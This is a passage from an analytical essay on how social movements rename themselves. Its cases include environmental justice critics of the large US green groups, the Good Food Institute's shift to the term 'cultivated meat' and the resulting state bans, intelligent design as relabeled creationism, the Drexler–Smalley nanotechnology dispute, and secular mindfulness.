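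The people who challenged the large groups in 1990 had mostly never belonged to them. In January, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race, Poverty Issues Grow Among Environmentalists*, the Gulf Coast Tenant Leadership Development Project in New Orleans joined other social justice groups in condemning the "whiteness" of the mainstream movement in a letter. In March, the Southwest Organizing Project (1990) in New Mexico sent the Group of Ten a letter with more than 100 signatures. The signatories wrote that farm workers were dying from pesticides and accused the ten organizations of playing "an equal role in the disruption of our communities".

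The Southwest Network for Environmental & Economic Justice, an alliance that grew out of the campaign, lists the main complaints. The large groups took money from polluting industries and did not answer to the communities they affected. They arranged "debt-for-nature" swaps, in which a poor country protects land in return for relief on its foreign debt, and did not consult the indigenous people who lived on that land. They also had too few people of colour in positions of power.

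The last complaint was the easiest to act on, and several groups promised to hire more widely. But *Letter of intent*, in High Country News, reports an activist's objection that this missed the point. The signatories had asked environmentalists to join a wider struggle for economic and social justice, rather than asking to join the environmentalists' programme. They also thought some of the ten were too close to industry and to Washington. Domingo Gonzales, a consultant to groups fighting water pollution in the Rio Grande Valley, told the Texas Observer (1991) that environmental organizations had access to officials but "never look at social and economic factors".

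In October 1991 about 650 leaders from more than 300 community groups met in Washington for the First National People of Color Environmental Leadership Summit. AlterNet's *Greens Get Real* (2000) reports that most environmental justice activists came to see their work as only distantly related to the mainstream movement, even though both used the word "environmental".

This division began before the movement became professional. The Sierra Club had concentrated on wilderness since 1892, long before it had lobbyists, and *The environmental movement and its critics* (Sills, 1975) already discussed the charge that environmentalists neglected the poor. But professional habits made the division harder to close. A group that recruits from leading law schools, raises money by post and works mainly in Washington has few chances to meet people who live beside a waste dump.

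### Critics, defenders and the Sierra Club's crisis

In *Losing Ground* (1995), the best-known critique of the large environmental organizations, the journalist Mark Dowie argued that they had become too polite. He said they relied on lobbying and lawsuits, sought friendly relations with companies and treated their members as a source of money. When their allies in government lost power, they had few people willing to act. Dowie placed his hopes in local and environmental justice groups. Skinner makes a similar criticism from the left in *Recycle or Reimagine*, arguing that the mainstream groups have gained members and visibility since the 1970s without a matching gain in political power.

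In *Foundations and the Environmental Movement* (2005), Robert Brulle and J. Craig Jenkins, co-author of the study of channelling in the black movement, examined foundation grants as a cause of professionalization. They found that most of the money went to established, professionally run organizations and very little to environmental justice or radical groups. In *Spinning Our Way to Sustainability?* (2006), they criticized consultants who thought environmentalists could recover by choosing better language, and argued that new words could not replace organized citizens. The climate bill failed in 2010 after a campaign of the kind they had warned against.

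In *Environment, Inc.* (2005), Christopher Bosso defended the large groups. He argued that they had grown from a movement into a permanent lobby, and that they needed to because environmental law had become technical and their opponents employed full-time experts. In his view, each group had found its own speciality, such as lawsuits, buying land or lobbying, so together they could do more than any single organization. They had also survived hostile presidents and congresses, and most of the laws of the 1970s were still in force. Staggenborg made the same argument about formal organizations in a smaller movement.

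Dowie and Bosso judge the groups by partly different standards. Bosso's evidence is strongest on defending existing laws, which lawyers can do for decades without much public enthusiasm. Dowie and Skocpol are more convincing about passing new laws against determined opposition, which requires voters whom politicians are afraid to disappoint.

Recent trouble at the Sierra Club fits neither account neatly. Fahrenthold and Brown (2025) reported in the *New York Times* article *The Sierra Club Embraced Social Justice. Then It Tore Itself Apart* that the club had lost about 60 per cent of the 4 million members and supporters it counted in 2019. Its political donations fell from $3.6 million in the 2020 election to nothing in 2024. In August 2025 the board unanimously dismissed the executive director, Ben Jealous, after what Hussain and Seidman (2025) describe in *Sierra Club in turmoil after board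 fires executive director* as an evaluation of his conduct. He had already clashed with staff over layoffs.

The *Times* reporters traced the decline to Donald Trump's first presidency, when donations were plentiful and the club's leaders took up racial justice, labour rights and other progressive causes. Why Evolution Is True's *Social justice wrecks the Sierra Club* (2025), a critical blog post, quotes their account of a late 2020 survey of dues-paying members. The members supported racial justice, but when they had to choose among priorities, they ranked climate change first and racism joint last. Legal Planet's *What the hell happened to the Sierra Club* (2025), a post on an environmental law blog, agrees that the leaders' choices may have fatally injured the organization.

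If that is right, the club's aims became broader and more radical, whereas Michels would predict more caution. The club had also moved some way towards what the letter-writers of 1990 wanted, and many of its paying members did not share the new priorities. But nobody has shown that the wider agenda caused most of the losses. Wylie (2025), writing to fellow volunteers in Pennsylvania, cited a rebuttal by the staff union, which blamed greater competition for donors. Many people who donated in 2017 because Trump alarmed them might also have stopped once he left office, whatever the club did.

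### Professional groups outside the United States

British experience suggests that professional lobbying can produce ambitious climate law. *The impacts of environmental movements* (Rootes and Nulman, 2014) describes how Friends of the Earth drafted a climate bill in 2005, worked with all the main parties and had its supporters write to their members of Parliament, 412 of whom, out of 646, signed declarations of support. The Climate Change Act of 2008 committed the country to cutting emissions by 80 per cent by 2050. The group's methods were entirely conventional, but it used local supporters as well as lobbyists, and no major party opposed the bill. The American failure may therefore be due more to partisan conflict than to professional organization.

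Professional organizations can also become more cautious for reasons that have little to do with changing beliefs. An organization with staff and savings has more to lose than a loose network does, even if its members are just as angry. In 1992 Friends of the Earth in Britain withdrew from a protest against a motorway at Twyford Down because defying a court order would have bankrupted it. British Earth First! activists called this a betrayal. Berny and Rootes recount that many Friends of the Earth members stayed as individuals and turned their T-shirts inside out to hide the logo. American groups face the same danger. In 2025 a North Dakota jury ordered Greenpeace to pay more than $660 million to a pipeline company over the Standing Rock protests, although the judge later cut the sum by about half.

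Established and radical groups can still cooperate. Berny and Rootes found that established British groups gave money, training and advice to direct-action networks, and used the attention these networks attracted to get meetings with ministers. Such cooperation is easy to miss in a history of public quarrels, and it makes the existence of a radical group weaker evidence that a movement has split.

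The history of one country cannot show how American environmentalism would have developed without its lawyers and foundations, or in a political system where 41 senators could not block a bill. Funding also differs between countries. The Dutch government paid environmental groups directly because it did not want industry to dominate policy debates, and the European Commission helped create and fund a federation of environmental groups in 1974. Comparing these groups with American ones that depended on foundations would be a better way to find out whether the source of the money, or simply having paid staff, makes a movement more cautious.

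## How alternative protein separated from animal rights

American environmental groups changed their staff and methods but kept calling themselves environmentalists. The founders of the Good Food Institute (GFI), the main non-profit promoting alternative protein, also changed their argument and vocabulary so that neither depended on the animal movement they came from. This makes GFI a more direct test of relabeling.

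### "Taking ethics off the table"

In 2016 Mercy For Animals, a charity that campaigns for farmed animals, set aside $540,000 to help launch GFI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Does Alternative Meat Need Philanthropy to Take It Beyond?* (2023). The charity's leaders came up with the idea and considered making GFI a division of their own organization, but decided on an independent body whose mission would also cover climate change and global health. Its first head was Bruce Friedrich, a former vice president of People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), where he had run campaigns against fast-food chains under names such as "McCruelty" and "Murder King".

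Friedrich doubted that those campaigns had done much to change what people ate. In 2016 he and a colleague told Animal Charity Evaluators that GFI was "taking ethics off the table" for consumers. They argued that most people choose food for its taste, price and convenience, so GFI would help companies match ordinary meat on all three. Plant-based meat then had less than 0.25 per cent of the American meat market. They estimated that raising this to 8 per cent, plant-based milk's share of the milk market, would save billions of animals a year.

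GFI was open with animal advocates about its purpose. In the same interview, the two said they hoped to eliminate as much animal suffering as possible. They planned to emphasize climate change and hunger when they approached governments and scientific funders. Friedrich also kept his own beliefs. In the podcast interview *Bruce Friedrich on Protein Alternatives and the Good Food Institute* (Hear This Idea), he said that the whole life of a caged hen is probably worse than the worst moments of most human lives. But he said that animal protection received much less institutional attention than food security, the environment and health.

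### From "in vitro" to "cultivated"

The names for meat grown from cells changed as its promoters turned to new audiences.

| Name | Main promoters | Intended audience | Why many promoters dropped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In vitro meat, 2000s | University scientists | Other scientists | It sounded like a laboratory product |
| Cultured meat, from about 2011 | Scientists, and later start-ups | Scientists and consumers | People thought of petri dishes or yogurt |
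| Clean meat, 2016 | GFI | Consumers | It implied that other meat was dirty |
| Cell-based meat, 2018 | Start-ups, with a meat-industry lobby | Meat companies and regulators | It put consumers off |
| Cultivated meat, 2019 | GFI and start-ups | All of these groups | Still in use |

Animal advocates were interested in the technology before GFI existed. In 2008 PETA offered $1 million to the first laboratory to make commercially viable "in vitro" chicken, and it said openly that it wanted to replace chicken factories and slaughter. Scientists themselves used the term "in vitro". *Making Sense of Making Meat*, a history by the sociologist Neil Stephens and colleagues, describes a 2011 workshop in Gothenburg, which Stephens attended, where researchers debated changing it. Some thought "cultured" would appeal more to consumers, while others preferred "in vitro" because it was scientifically accurate.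 "Cultured" became the usual term after the Dutch scientist Mark Post presented a burger under that name in 2013. Many of those most attached to "in vitro" became less visible in the field, and some left. The new name may not have been the cause, because the work was also moving from universities to start-ups.

GFI began promoting the term "clean meat" in 2016. In *Clean Meat*, published in HuffPost, it argued that the term would remind people of clean energy and draw attention to the absence of bacteria and drug residues. GFI's own research had found consumer acceptance 20 to 25 per cent higher for "clean meat" than for "cultured meat". Post and New Harvest, an older non-profit that funds research, did not adopt the new term. According to Stephens and his colleagues, a person's choice of term sometimes showed whether they were closer to GFI or to New Harvest.

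The name "clean meat" offended meat producers. Danielle Beck of the National Cattlemen's Beef Association told Medical Xpress (2018) that it "implies that traditional beef is dirty". GFI had some warning, because a rancher and a group that certifies humane farms had objected in KQED's *Digested*, published the week GFI announced the term. The NZ Herald reported that Post told an interviewer "clean meat" could not be translated into Dutch, French or German.

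In August 2018 the start-up Memphis Meats, now called Upside Foods, and the North American Meat Institute, a lobby for meat companies, wrote to President Trump to ask for clear regulation of what they called "cell-based meat" (FoodNavigator-USA, *Memphis Meats, NAMI*, 2018). Soon afterwards, a group of start-ups agreed to use this name when dealing with meat companies and regulators. One person at their meeting explained the reasoning: "Losers will fight you, winners will fight with you" (FoodNavigator-USA, *Cultured meat cos agree to replace term 'clean meat' with 'cell-based meat'*, 2018). This is good evidence of motive, because the speaker said it within days of the decision, before there were any results to justify.

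GFI was testing names on consumers at the same time. "Cell-based meat" came last for appeal, and "slaughter-free meat" was the only name that did well on every measure. GFI still rejected the name. Good Food Institute's *How we talk about meat grown without animals* explains that "slaughter-free" might not be neutral enough to bring all sides together, but describes this as a "hunch" for which GFI had no data. This suggests that GFI's reason for leaving animals out had changed. In 2016 Friedrich had said that ethics did not sell to consumers. Two years later, consumers in GFI's tests liked a name that mentioned slaughter, but GFI rejected it for the sake of meat producers and other institutions.

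Mattson, a food development company, then offered to find a better name for free. Its president, Barb Stuckey, disliked "cell-based" because "consumers don't want to eat science", as she put it in FoodNavigator-USA's *'Cultivated' meat could be the most-consumer-friendly term for cell-cultured meat* (2019). The Good Food Institute's *Meat Cultivation* (2019) describes how Mattson, GFI and Memphis Meats came up with more than 400 names. They wanted one that was appealing, descriptive, distinct from other kinds of meat and neutral between interest groups. "Cultivated" reminded people in focus groups of farming and care. Friedrich's *Cultivated meat* reports that 75 per cent of the 44 companies that answered a GFI poll in September 2021 preferred "cultivated", while only one preferred "cell-based".

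*The big business of sustainable food production and consumption* (Mylan et al., 2023) describes "alternative protein" as an umbrella term for plant-based substitutes and other new sources of protein. Because it is broader than "cultivated", it did not replace that term. It also makes the subject easier to raise with officials who have no interest in vegetarianism. For example, GFI has urged the US Department of Defense to fund food made with biotechnology as a matter of national security. Ingredients Network reports that GFI's European branch now also talks about "protein diversification", which does not even imply that people should eat less meat.

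### Which allies arrived, and when

Until 2017, cultivated-meat start-ups got most of their money from rich individuals, venture capital funds and programmes for new technology companies. Then some of the biggest livestock companies began to invest, including Tyson Foods, Cargill and the German poultry producer PHW. By 2022 JBS, the world's largest meat company, was putting $100 million into cultivated meat, Friedrich told McKenzie (2022) in *Reinventing meat to stave off climate crisis—and the next pandemic*.

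Tyson and Cargill already owned shares in Memphis Meats when it adopted the term "cell-based" in August 2018, so the name did not attract these first investors. GFI had spent the previous two years promoting "clean meat". Netscape had likewise decided to publish its code before anyone said "open source". Memphis Meats may instead have chosen a name that the meat producers among its owners could accept. GFI was emphasizing taste and price before these investments, so the change of argument may have helped. But Stephens and his colleagues see a simpler business motive, which is that the meat companies wanted to keep track of a possible competitor.

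Sarah Sorscher of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, thought the meat industry had been clever to invest in the start-ups challenging it. "They are the meat industry," she said of the start-ups, in a report republished by the Genetic Literacy Project. Friedrich welcomed the investment because large meat companies know how to supply millions of customers, and because a company that expects to profit from new products is less likely to lobby against them. GFI also began to talk about "transforming" animal agriculture instead of "disrupting" it. The investments would amount to co-optation if the meat companies used them only to protect their existing business. The companies still sell ordinary meat, but GFI never asked them to stop. The charge would be clearly justified only if they bought up the new products and then neglected them.

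Governments fit the predictions of framing theory better than meat companies do. Public funding for alternative protein worldwide doubled to $635 million in 2022, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Much of it came from governments that had their own reasons to worry about the food supply. In Food Technology's *Making the Case for Alt-Meat*, Friedrich says Israel, Singapore, South Korea and Japan are leaders in the field because they cannot feed themselves. These governments were worried about food long before GFI existed, so they might have funded the research anyway, but an animal rights argument would have given them less reason to.

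GFI's own grants show more directly how it helped attract public money. In 2019 it gave Amy Rowat, a biophysicist at the University of California, Los Angeles, $250,000 to grow beef with marbled fat. Her laboratory later received a total of $1.6 million from two federal agencies and a share of the $5 million that California granted its state university system for cultivated-meat research. By GFI's own estimate in 2023, its grants, which then totalled more than $13 million, had helped bring in another $16.9 million from governments, though some of the scientists might have won the public grants without GFI's help.

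The US Food and Drug Administration cleared Upside's chicken in November 2022, and by January 2026 five companies had permission to sell cultivated meat or fish in the United States, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Challenge to Texas lab-grown meat ban can move forward, federal judge says* (2026). The joint letter of 2018 may have helped settle each agency's role, but the approvals depended on evidence of safety, regardless of what the products were called.

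### Falling investment and sales

American sales of plant-based meat more than doubled between 2017 and 2020 and then stopped growing. In 2022 plant-based meat made up 2.5 per cent of packaged meat sales. Its sales have since fallen, to about $1.2 billion in 2024, 7 per cent less than the year before. Private investment in alternative protein fell further. By GFI's count, it peaked at about $5 billion in 2021 and fell to about $1.1 billion by 2024. More than a dozen start-ups closed in 2023, and Upside, which had been valued at more than a billion dollars, struggled to produce on a large scale.

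GFI and its allies had used much the same argument throughout the boom and the slump, so it cannot easily explain both. Price better explains the weak sales. In 2023 Friedrich said a Beyond or Impossible burger cost roughly twice as much as ordinary ground beef. A year earlier he had told McKenzie that only the Impossible Burger matched meat on taste, and that some connoisseurs could tell even that from meat. Many people seem to have tried the products once and not bought them again. Investors had another reason to withdraw, because interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and made all risky young companies less attractive.

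Cultivated meat also faces a technical problem. In 2018, Open Philanthropy, by then one of the field's main funders, commissioned a study from the chemical engineer David Humbird. He concluded that the cost and difficulty of growing cells in large tanks could prevent cultivated meat from ever replacing much ordinary meat. Open Philanthropy then became more interested in plant-based and fermented products, and in persuading governments to fund cultivated meat research.

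Experiments with the word "vegan" suggest that companies have some reason to leave it off their labels. Doing so can persuade shoppers to try a product, but it doesn't give them a reason to keep paying double for it. Relabeling removed one objection to alternative protein but did not solve taste and price, the two problems that Friedrich himself considered decisive.

### What supporters of the state bans say

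In May 2024 Florida became the first American state to ban the sale of cultivated meat. By March 2026 Alabama, Indiana, Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska and Texas had followed, according to WLRN's *Appeals court upholds Florida's ban on lab-grown meat* (2026). The Texas ban lasts two years. All seven states had Republican governors. But Friedrich maintains that alternative meat has remained bipartisan, and gives this as a reason for GFI not to moralize about food.

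Public statements by officials in Florida and Texas show what they wanted voters to worry about:

- Ron DeSantis, Florida's governor, said that he was fighting "the global elite's plan" to make people eat meat from a petri dish, or insects, and promised to "save our beef".
- Wilton Simpson, Florida's agriculture commissioner, who owns a farm, blamed "a liberal agenda to shut down farms" and questioned the product's safety.
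- Sid Miller, the Texas agriculture commissioner, called it "a Trojan horse" that threatened rural livelihoods and food safety, and contrasted "real ranchers" with billionaires.

None of the three men mentioned animal rights in these statements. They all defended farmers or ranchers, and each also attacked the global elite, liberals or billionaires. If officials in the other five states argued the same way, GFI kept animal rights out of the debate, but this did not prevent the bans. Some of the supporters that alternative protein gained may have made it easier to attack. Bill Gates promoted it, and Jeff Bezos's Earth Fund gave GFI $5.5 million in 2023, so politicians could easily link it to billionaires.

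Ranchers also differ from the companies that buy their cattle, because Tyson can sell cultivated meat alongside ordinary meat, while a rancher has only cattle to sell. The start-ups' 2018 plan to turn the losers from their technology into winners could therefore work for meat processors and still leave ranchers with strong reasons to oppose cultivated meat. However, Scott-Reid (2025), in *Lab-Grown Meat Bans Are Spreading*, found some ranchers who were speaking out against the bans.

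Upside sued Florida, arguing that the federal Poultry Products Inspection Act overrode the ban. The Act stops states from adding their own rules about the ingredients, premises, facilities or operations of federally inspected plants. In March 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against the company. Mondaq's *Lab-Grown Meat Meets The Supremacy Clause* explains that the judges saw the ban as a restriction on a product, which states may impose, rather than a rule about how a factory operates. They relied partly on earlier rulings that had allowed state horsemeat bans, which many animal advocates supported. Protein Report's *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge* (2026) predicted in October that the decision would encourage other states to pass similar laws.

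In the Texas case, Upside and Wildtype, which grows salmon from cells, argue instead that the ban unconstitutionally protects the state's own producers from out-of-state competitors. In January 2026 a judge let the case go ahead but left the ban in force. Miller called the ruling "an assault on Texas ranchers" and said Texas would always choose its own farmers and ranchers. His comments help him politically, but they may also help the companies, which have to show that the state meant to favour local business.

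### Who may say "meat" and "burger"

The start-ups changed the adjective several times but always kept the word "meat". *Join our team, change the world*, a study of the companies' recruitment videos, observes that the companies' main claim is that their product is meat made in a different way. This claim suits consumers who do not want to give anything up. It also put the industry in dispute with ranchers, who considered the word "meat" theirs.

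In 2018 the US Cattlemen's Association asked the federal government to reserve "beef" and "meat" for animals "born, raised, and harvested in the traditional manner". Missouri passed a similar law that year, and GFI joined a lawsuit against it. By 2022 GFI and the American Civil Liberties Union had sued three states over such labeling laws, arguing that the laws violated free speech. A federal court blocked Arkansas's law as it applied to the plant-based company Tofurky. An appeals court allowed Louisiana's law to stand, but only after reading it as a ban on deliberately misleading labels.

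Europe has had the same argument. In October 2025 the European Parliament voted 355 to 247 to reserve names such as "burger", "steak" and "sausage" for meat, although the change needed national governments' agreement to become law. Céline Imart, the French member who proposed it, argued that these names belong to livestock farmers. Like the reasons given in Texas, hers was about farmers' interests rather than animals.

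Opponents have also kept their own names for cultivated meat. *Nomenclature of cell-cultivated meat & seafood products* reports that groups representing the traditional meat industry mainly suggested "lab-grown", which earlier surveys had linked with disgust. The judge who wrote the Florida ruling also used "lab-grown". American regulators have tended to say "cell-cultured", usually without the word "meat". GFI could persuade companies to say "cultivated", but it could not make courts or opponents use the term.

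### The animal advocates' objection

Animal Charity Evaluators asked GFI in 2016 why it was not trying to change public attitudes. The question reflects an objection much like Richard Stallman's complaint about open source. If people stop buying slaughtered chicken because a substitute is cheaper, animals suffer less, but people have learned nothing about what humans owe to chickens and may go back if the price changes. They also have no new reason to object to using animals for leather, research or entertainment, where the substitute does not help.

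Friedrich and his colleague replied that other charities were already working on attitudes, and that GFI could reach people whom moral arguments did not. They also thought that attitudes might change after diets do. Tobias Leenaert, an animal advocate, had suggested that people who eat meat have a motive to believe it is acceptable, and that they can consider the question more honestly once they no longer depend on slaughter for food. This is plausible, but nobody can test it on a large scale until the substitutes are good and cheap enough for most people to switch.

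Friedrich also argues that moral persuasion has failed. Global meat consumption has set a new record every year for more than 60 years, even though activists have persuaded millions of people to change their diet. The figures do not show what would have happened without those activists, and Friedrich himself says that people eat more meat as they grow richer. By the same standard, GFI has not succeeded either, because meat consumption kept rising throughout its first decade. Andy Jarvis of the Bezos Earth Fund pointed out that even if alternative protein won 10 per cent of the market within a decade, growing demand for animal products would cancel the gain.

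A moral campaign that falls short may still change some people's beliefs, which they can act on in other ways. A cheaper substitute would save animals even if nobody's beliefs changed, but one that stays expensive achieves very little, so it is risky for a movement to rely on products alone. Leah Garcés, head of GFI's parent organization, Mercy For Animals, argues that the industry also needs a change in how people think about food. "If nobody buys them, who cares?" she asked about the products GFI promotes. Although Mercy For Animals disagrees with this part of GFI's theory, it still helps to sell the products. It presses college dining halls and restaurants to serve more plant-based dishes, and Garcés compares it to "a giant marketing agency" for the industry.

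Other critics on the left object that plant-based meat is heavily processed, depends on large single-crop farms and strengthens big companies. Friedrich accepts that tofu is better for the environment but says people will eat the new products instead of meat, not instead of tofu. He told McKenzie it was "bizarre" for activists to oppose something that made existing products much less harmful.

### Donors and staff

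GFI's income grew from about $2.9 million in 2016 to almost $43 million in 2021. Individuals who gave at least $25,000 a year provided about 61 per cent of its support, and foundations about 26 per cent. These figures do not show how many of the individuals gave out of concern for animals, but several of the field's largest known donors did. By 2023 Open Philanthropy had disclosed more than $17 million in grants for alternatives to animal products, all from its farm-animal welfare programme. In 2023 Satish Karandikar, a major donor to animal causes, used his Ahimsa Foundation to put $16 million into Eat Just, which makes cultivated chicken and plant-based eggs.

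The newer donors have other motives. Jarvis says the Bezos Earth Fund sees alternative protein as "climate tech". The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark promised $18 million in 2022 for research on plant-based food. GFI has therefore added climate and research funders without losing its animal-welfare donors. McCarthy and Zald would expect this wider range of funders to make GFI less dependent on any one funder.

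The evidence about staff is weaker. Friedrich, now GFI's president, is still a vegan. GFI had about 200 employees by 2023, and he told McKenzie that scientists were the largest group among them. That suggests GFI recruits more for expertise than for a history of activism, but some of the scientists may also have joined to help animals.

Some outside researchers still think of GFI as a campaign. Ricardo San Martin, who directs an alternative meat laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, has taken money from both GFI and Open Philanthropy. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that his team treats GFI's statistics "with a grain of salt", because people who are fully persuaded of something become fanatics. He was objecting to GFI's optimism about the technology, and leaving animal rights out of its arguments had not moderated that optimism.

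## Intelligent design, nanotechnology and mindfulness

Open source and cultivated meat are well-known examples of relabeling partly because both attracted powerful allies. A record that favours successes can make relabeling look far more effective than it is. Suppose 100 causes change their names and ten win the allies they wanted. If historians write about eight of the ten successes but only five of the 90 failures, readers will find that relabeling worked in eight cases out of 13, when the true rate is one in ten. The real numbers are unknown because nobody keeps a list of causes that changed their names.

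People tend to remember famous failures of relabeling as something else. Intelligent design is known as a deception that a court exposed, and nanotechnology's early history is usually told as a quarrel between scientists, although names mattered a great deal in both. Hospitals did adopt mindfulness meditation, but critics say it lost its ethics in the process. We cannot estimate the true success rate from these three cases either, because each left unusually good records: a lawsuit, a published debate and a founder's memoir. But they show some ways a new label can go wrong that a history of successes would miss.

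### How a textbook replaced "creation"

In 1987 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Edwards v. Aguillard* that states could not require schools to balance the teaching of evolution with forms of creationism (Education Week, 2005). At the time, the Foundation for Thought and Ethics was preparing a biology textbook that argued for creation. Dean Kenyon, one of its two authors, had given the losing side a statement defending "creation science" as the only alternative to evolution.

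The 1983 manuscript was titled *Creation Biology Textbook Supplement*. Later drafts were titled *Biology and Creation*, then *Biology and Origins*, and finally *Of Pandas and People*, which the foundation published in 1989 and revised in 1993. The text changed much less than the title. The 1986 and 1987 drafts defined "creation" to mean that forms of life "began abruptly through the agency of an intelligent creator", with fish already having fins and birds already having feathers. The 1993 edition uses almost the same sentence to define "intelligent design", but replaces the creator with "an intelligent agency".

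These drafts became public through a lawsuit over a school board's policy in Dover, Pennsylvania. In October 2004 the board voted 6 to 3 to make students aware of "gaps/problems" in Darwin's theory and of alternatives including intelligent design, according to the federal district court's opinion in *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* (2005). Teachers had to read students a statement that referred them to copies of *Pandas* in the school library. Eleven parents sued, and their lawyers subpoenaed the drafts, according to the ACLU's *Expert Witness in Kitzmiller v. Dover Says Intelligent Design is Disguised Creationism*.

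The philosopher Barbara Forrest, the parents' expert witness, compared the versions side by side in *Supplement to Expert Witness Report* (2005). A colleague's program searched for matching passages at least ten words long and found many sentences that had survived from 1983 to 1993 with little change. In court, Forrest showed charts of how often "creation" and "design" appeared in each draft. *I guess ID really was "Creationism's Trojan Horse" after all* (2005), a Panda's Thumb blog post that reproduced the charts, describes a dramatic switch from one word to the other.

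Jon Buell, the foundation's president, said that "creation" was only a "placeholder" in an early version. Forrest replied that the early drafts used both terms for the same idea. The 1983 manuscript says that creationists regard water as a major example of "intelligent design in nature". A reviewer also wrote in its margin that the authors should add the word "creationist" to one passage so that readers would know which explanation it favoured. Authors have no reason to take such care over a placeholder. The drafts also show that "intelligent design" was in use before the 1987 ruling, so the phrase was not invented to get around it. After the ruling, the authors kept the term that sounded less religious.

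The parents' lawyers argued that the authors had "merely switched labels", according to the copy of their proposed findings in the TalkOrigins Archive, a website about the evolution dispute. Judge John E. Jones agreed, concluding that intelligent design was "a mere relabeling of creationism, and not a scientific theory" (quoted in Education Week, 2006). He also had evidence that several board members had argued for the policy in openly religious terms at public meetings, which he describes in a part of his opinion titled *Application of the Endorsement Test to the ID Policy*. A more discreet board would have been harder to beat, though the parents would still have had the drafts. The ruling binds only one federal district, and Jones wrote that people could still study and debate intelligent design outside the science classroom.

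The new label did better inside the movement. Creationists disagree about whether the earth is thousands or billions of years old, and the 1993 book says that "design proponents" are divided on the question. Forrest calls this a "big tent" strategy, which kept the political support of young-earth creationists. It fits framing theory's expectation that a name both camps can use will cause fewer splits.

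### Nanotechnology without Drexler

Christine Peterson, who proposed the term "open source", had founded the Foresight Institute with the engineer Eric Drexler to prepare the world for nanotechnology. Drexler says he introduced the word "nanotechnology" in the mid-1980s for technology based on "assemblers", machines that would build things by holding molecules in exactly the right position to react. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he predicted that assemblers could make almost anything without pollution, but warned that self-copying assemblers could threaten life on Earth.

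Other scientists began to use the word for any research on very small structures, and the US government named a large funding programme the National Nanotechnology Initiative. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, dates the initiative to 2003, but the effort was under way earlier. An open letter by Drexler on the Foresight Institute's website cites an October 2000 article about crafting a national nanotechnology effort. Muehlhauser writes that the initiative largely excluded Drexler and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science, which now makes up most of what people call nanotechnology.

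Richard Smalley, a Nobel prize-winning chemist, had campaigned for a national research effort but thought assemblers were impossible. He and Drexler argued about this in letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003 as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, with an introduction by Baum (2003).

Smalley first objected that an assembler would need many "fingers" to control every atom in a reaction. The fingers would be too fat to fit in the space, and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered that his machines would position whole molecules, much as enzymes do, so they would need no such fingers. Smalley then pointed out that enzymes work in water, where they cannot make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes, only computer-controlled conveyors and positioning devices. Smalley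 thought that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction. Neither persuaded the other, and they had no experiment to appeal to because nobody had built an assembler.

The dispute was also about public support. Smalley believed that talk of runaway machines threatened funding for all nanotechnology. He had recently read 30 essays by Texas schoolchildren. Nearly half assumed that self-copying "nanobots" were possible, and most were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Drexler said he had always presented the dangers as a reason for America and its allies to do more research, and that false reassurance would lead to a backlash.

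By then Drexler had started to call his goal "molecular manufacturing", because "nanotechnology" now covered so many activities. Most relabelers choose a new name to gain allies, but he needed one because other people had taken the old one. Smalley, who later argued for leaving Drexler's vision out, told him that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own work in the field.

The New Atlantis (2004) argued that members of Congress thought they were investing in molecular manufacturing, while the industry's representatives dismissed it as fantasy and had much more modest aims. If so, Drexler's ideas helped raise money for a programme that rejected them, which comes close to co-optation. But the magazine favoured Drexler and cited no survey of what lawmakers believed. The scientists who left assemblers out may also have been right. If assemblers cannot work, the government had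 good reason to fund something else.

### Meditation in a hospital

Jon Kabat-Zinn, a molecular biologist who had directed a Zen centre, joined the University of Massachusetts Medical School in 1976. In *Some Reflections on the Origins of MBSR*, Kabat-Zinn (2011) recalls that on a retreat three years later he had the idea of teaching meditation to people who would never visit a meditation centre. He asked the directors of the hospital's primary care, pain and orthopaedic clinics how many of their patients they could help, and they typically said 10 to 20 per cent. He offered to teach the rest an eight-week course in yoga and what he liked to call "Buddhist meditation without the Buddhism". The directors sent him patients, and within a year the chief of medicine suggested that the programme join his department.

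Kabat-Zinn says he "bent over backward" to stop the course from seeming Buddhist, New Age or "flakey". With patients he never used "dharma", the word for the Buddha's teachings and the truths about suffering they describe. He chose the name "stress reduction" because almost everyone could relate to it, and because some scholars translate *dukkha*, the Buddhist term for suffering, as "stress". An instructor could ask patients to pay close attention to their pain and notice that it kept changing, without telling them that impermanence is a Buddhist doctrine. A few years later the Stress Reduction and Relaxation Program became the Stress Reduction Clinic, "to normalize it" as a hospital service.

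The secular name probably helped with patients and insurers, but it does not explain the first referrals, because Kabat-Zinn had told the clinic directors about the Buddhist connection. He was also offering to take patients they could not help, which would have been attractive under many names. Clinical interest was already growing before there was scientific proof. *Mindfulness-Based Interventions in Context* (Kabat-Zinn, 2003) discusses a review which suggested that such courses worked but that the field needed better-designed studies.

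Once the clinic was established, Kabat-Zinn brought back some of the language he had avoided. His 1990 book included a preface by the Vietnamese Zen teacher Thich Nhat Hanh, though he had hesitated to print it because it used the word "dharma" four times. In the early 1990s he began to call the course "mindfulness-based stress reduction", to set it apart from stress programmes with no basis in Buddhist teaching. Demand did not suffer, and Lion's Roar's *Jon Kabat-Zinn*, a profile in a Buddhist magazine, reports that inquiries soared after a television documentary featured the clinic in 1993.

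Mindfulness then spread to schools, companies, prisons and the US military, and some Buddhists objected to how it had changed. Loy and Purser (2013), in *Beyond McMindfulness*, argued that mindfulness in the Buddhist tradition depends on how a person speaks, acts and earns a living, and has never been an ethically neutral way to relax or concentrate. They understood why teachers had separated the practice from religion, but called the result "a Faustian bargain" (quoted in the Buddhist magazine Tricycle). Purser's later book, *McMindfulness*, adds the political complaint that such training makes individuals responsible for problems that society causes. An overworked employee, for example, might learn to tolerate a workload that the company ought to reduce.

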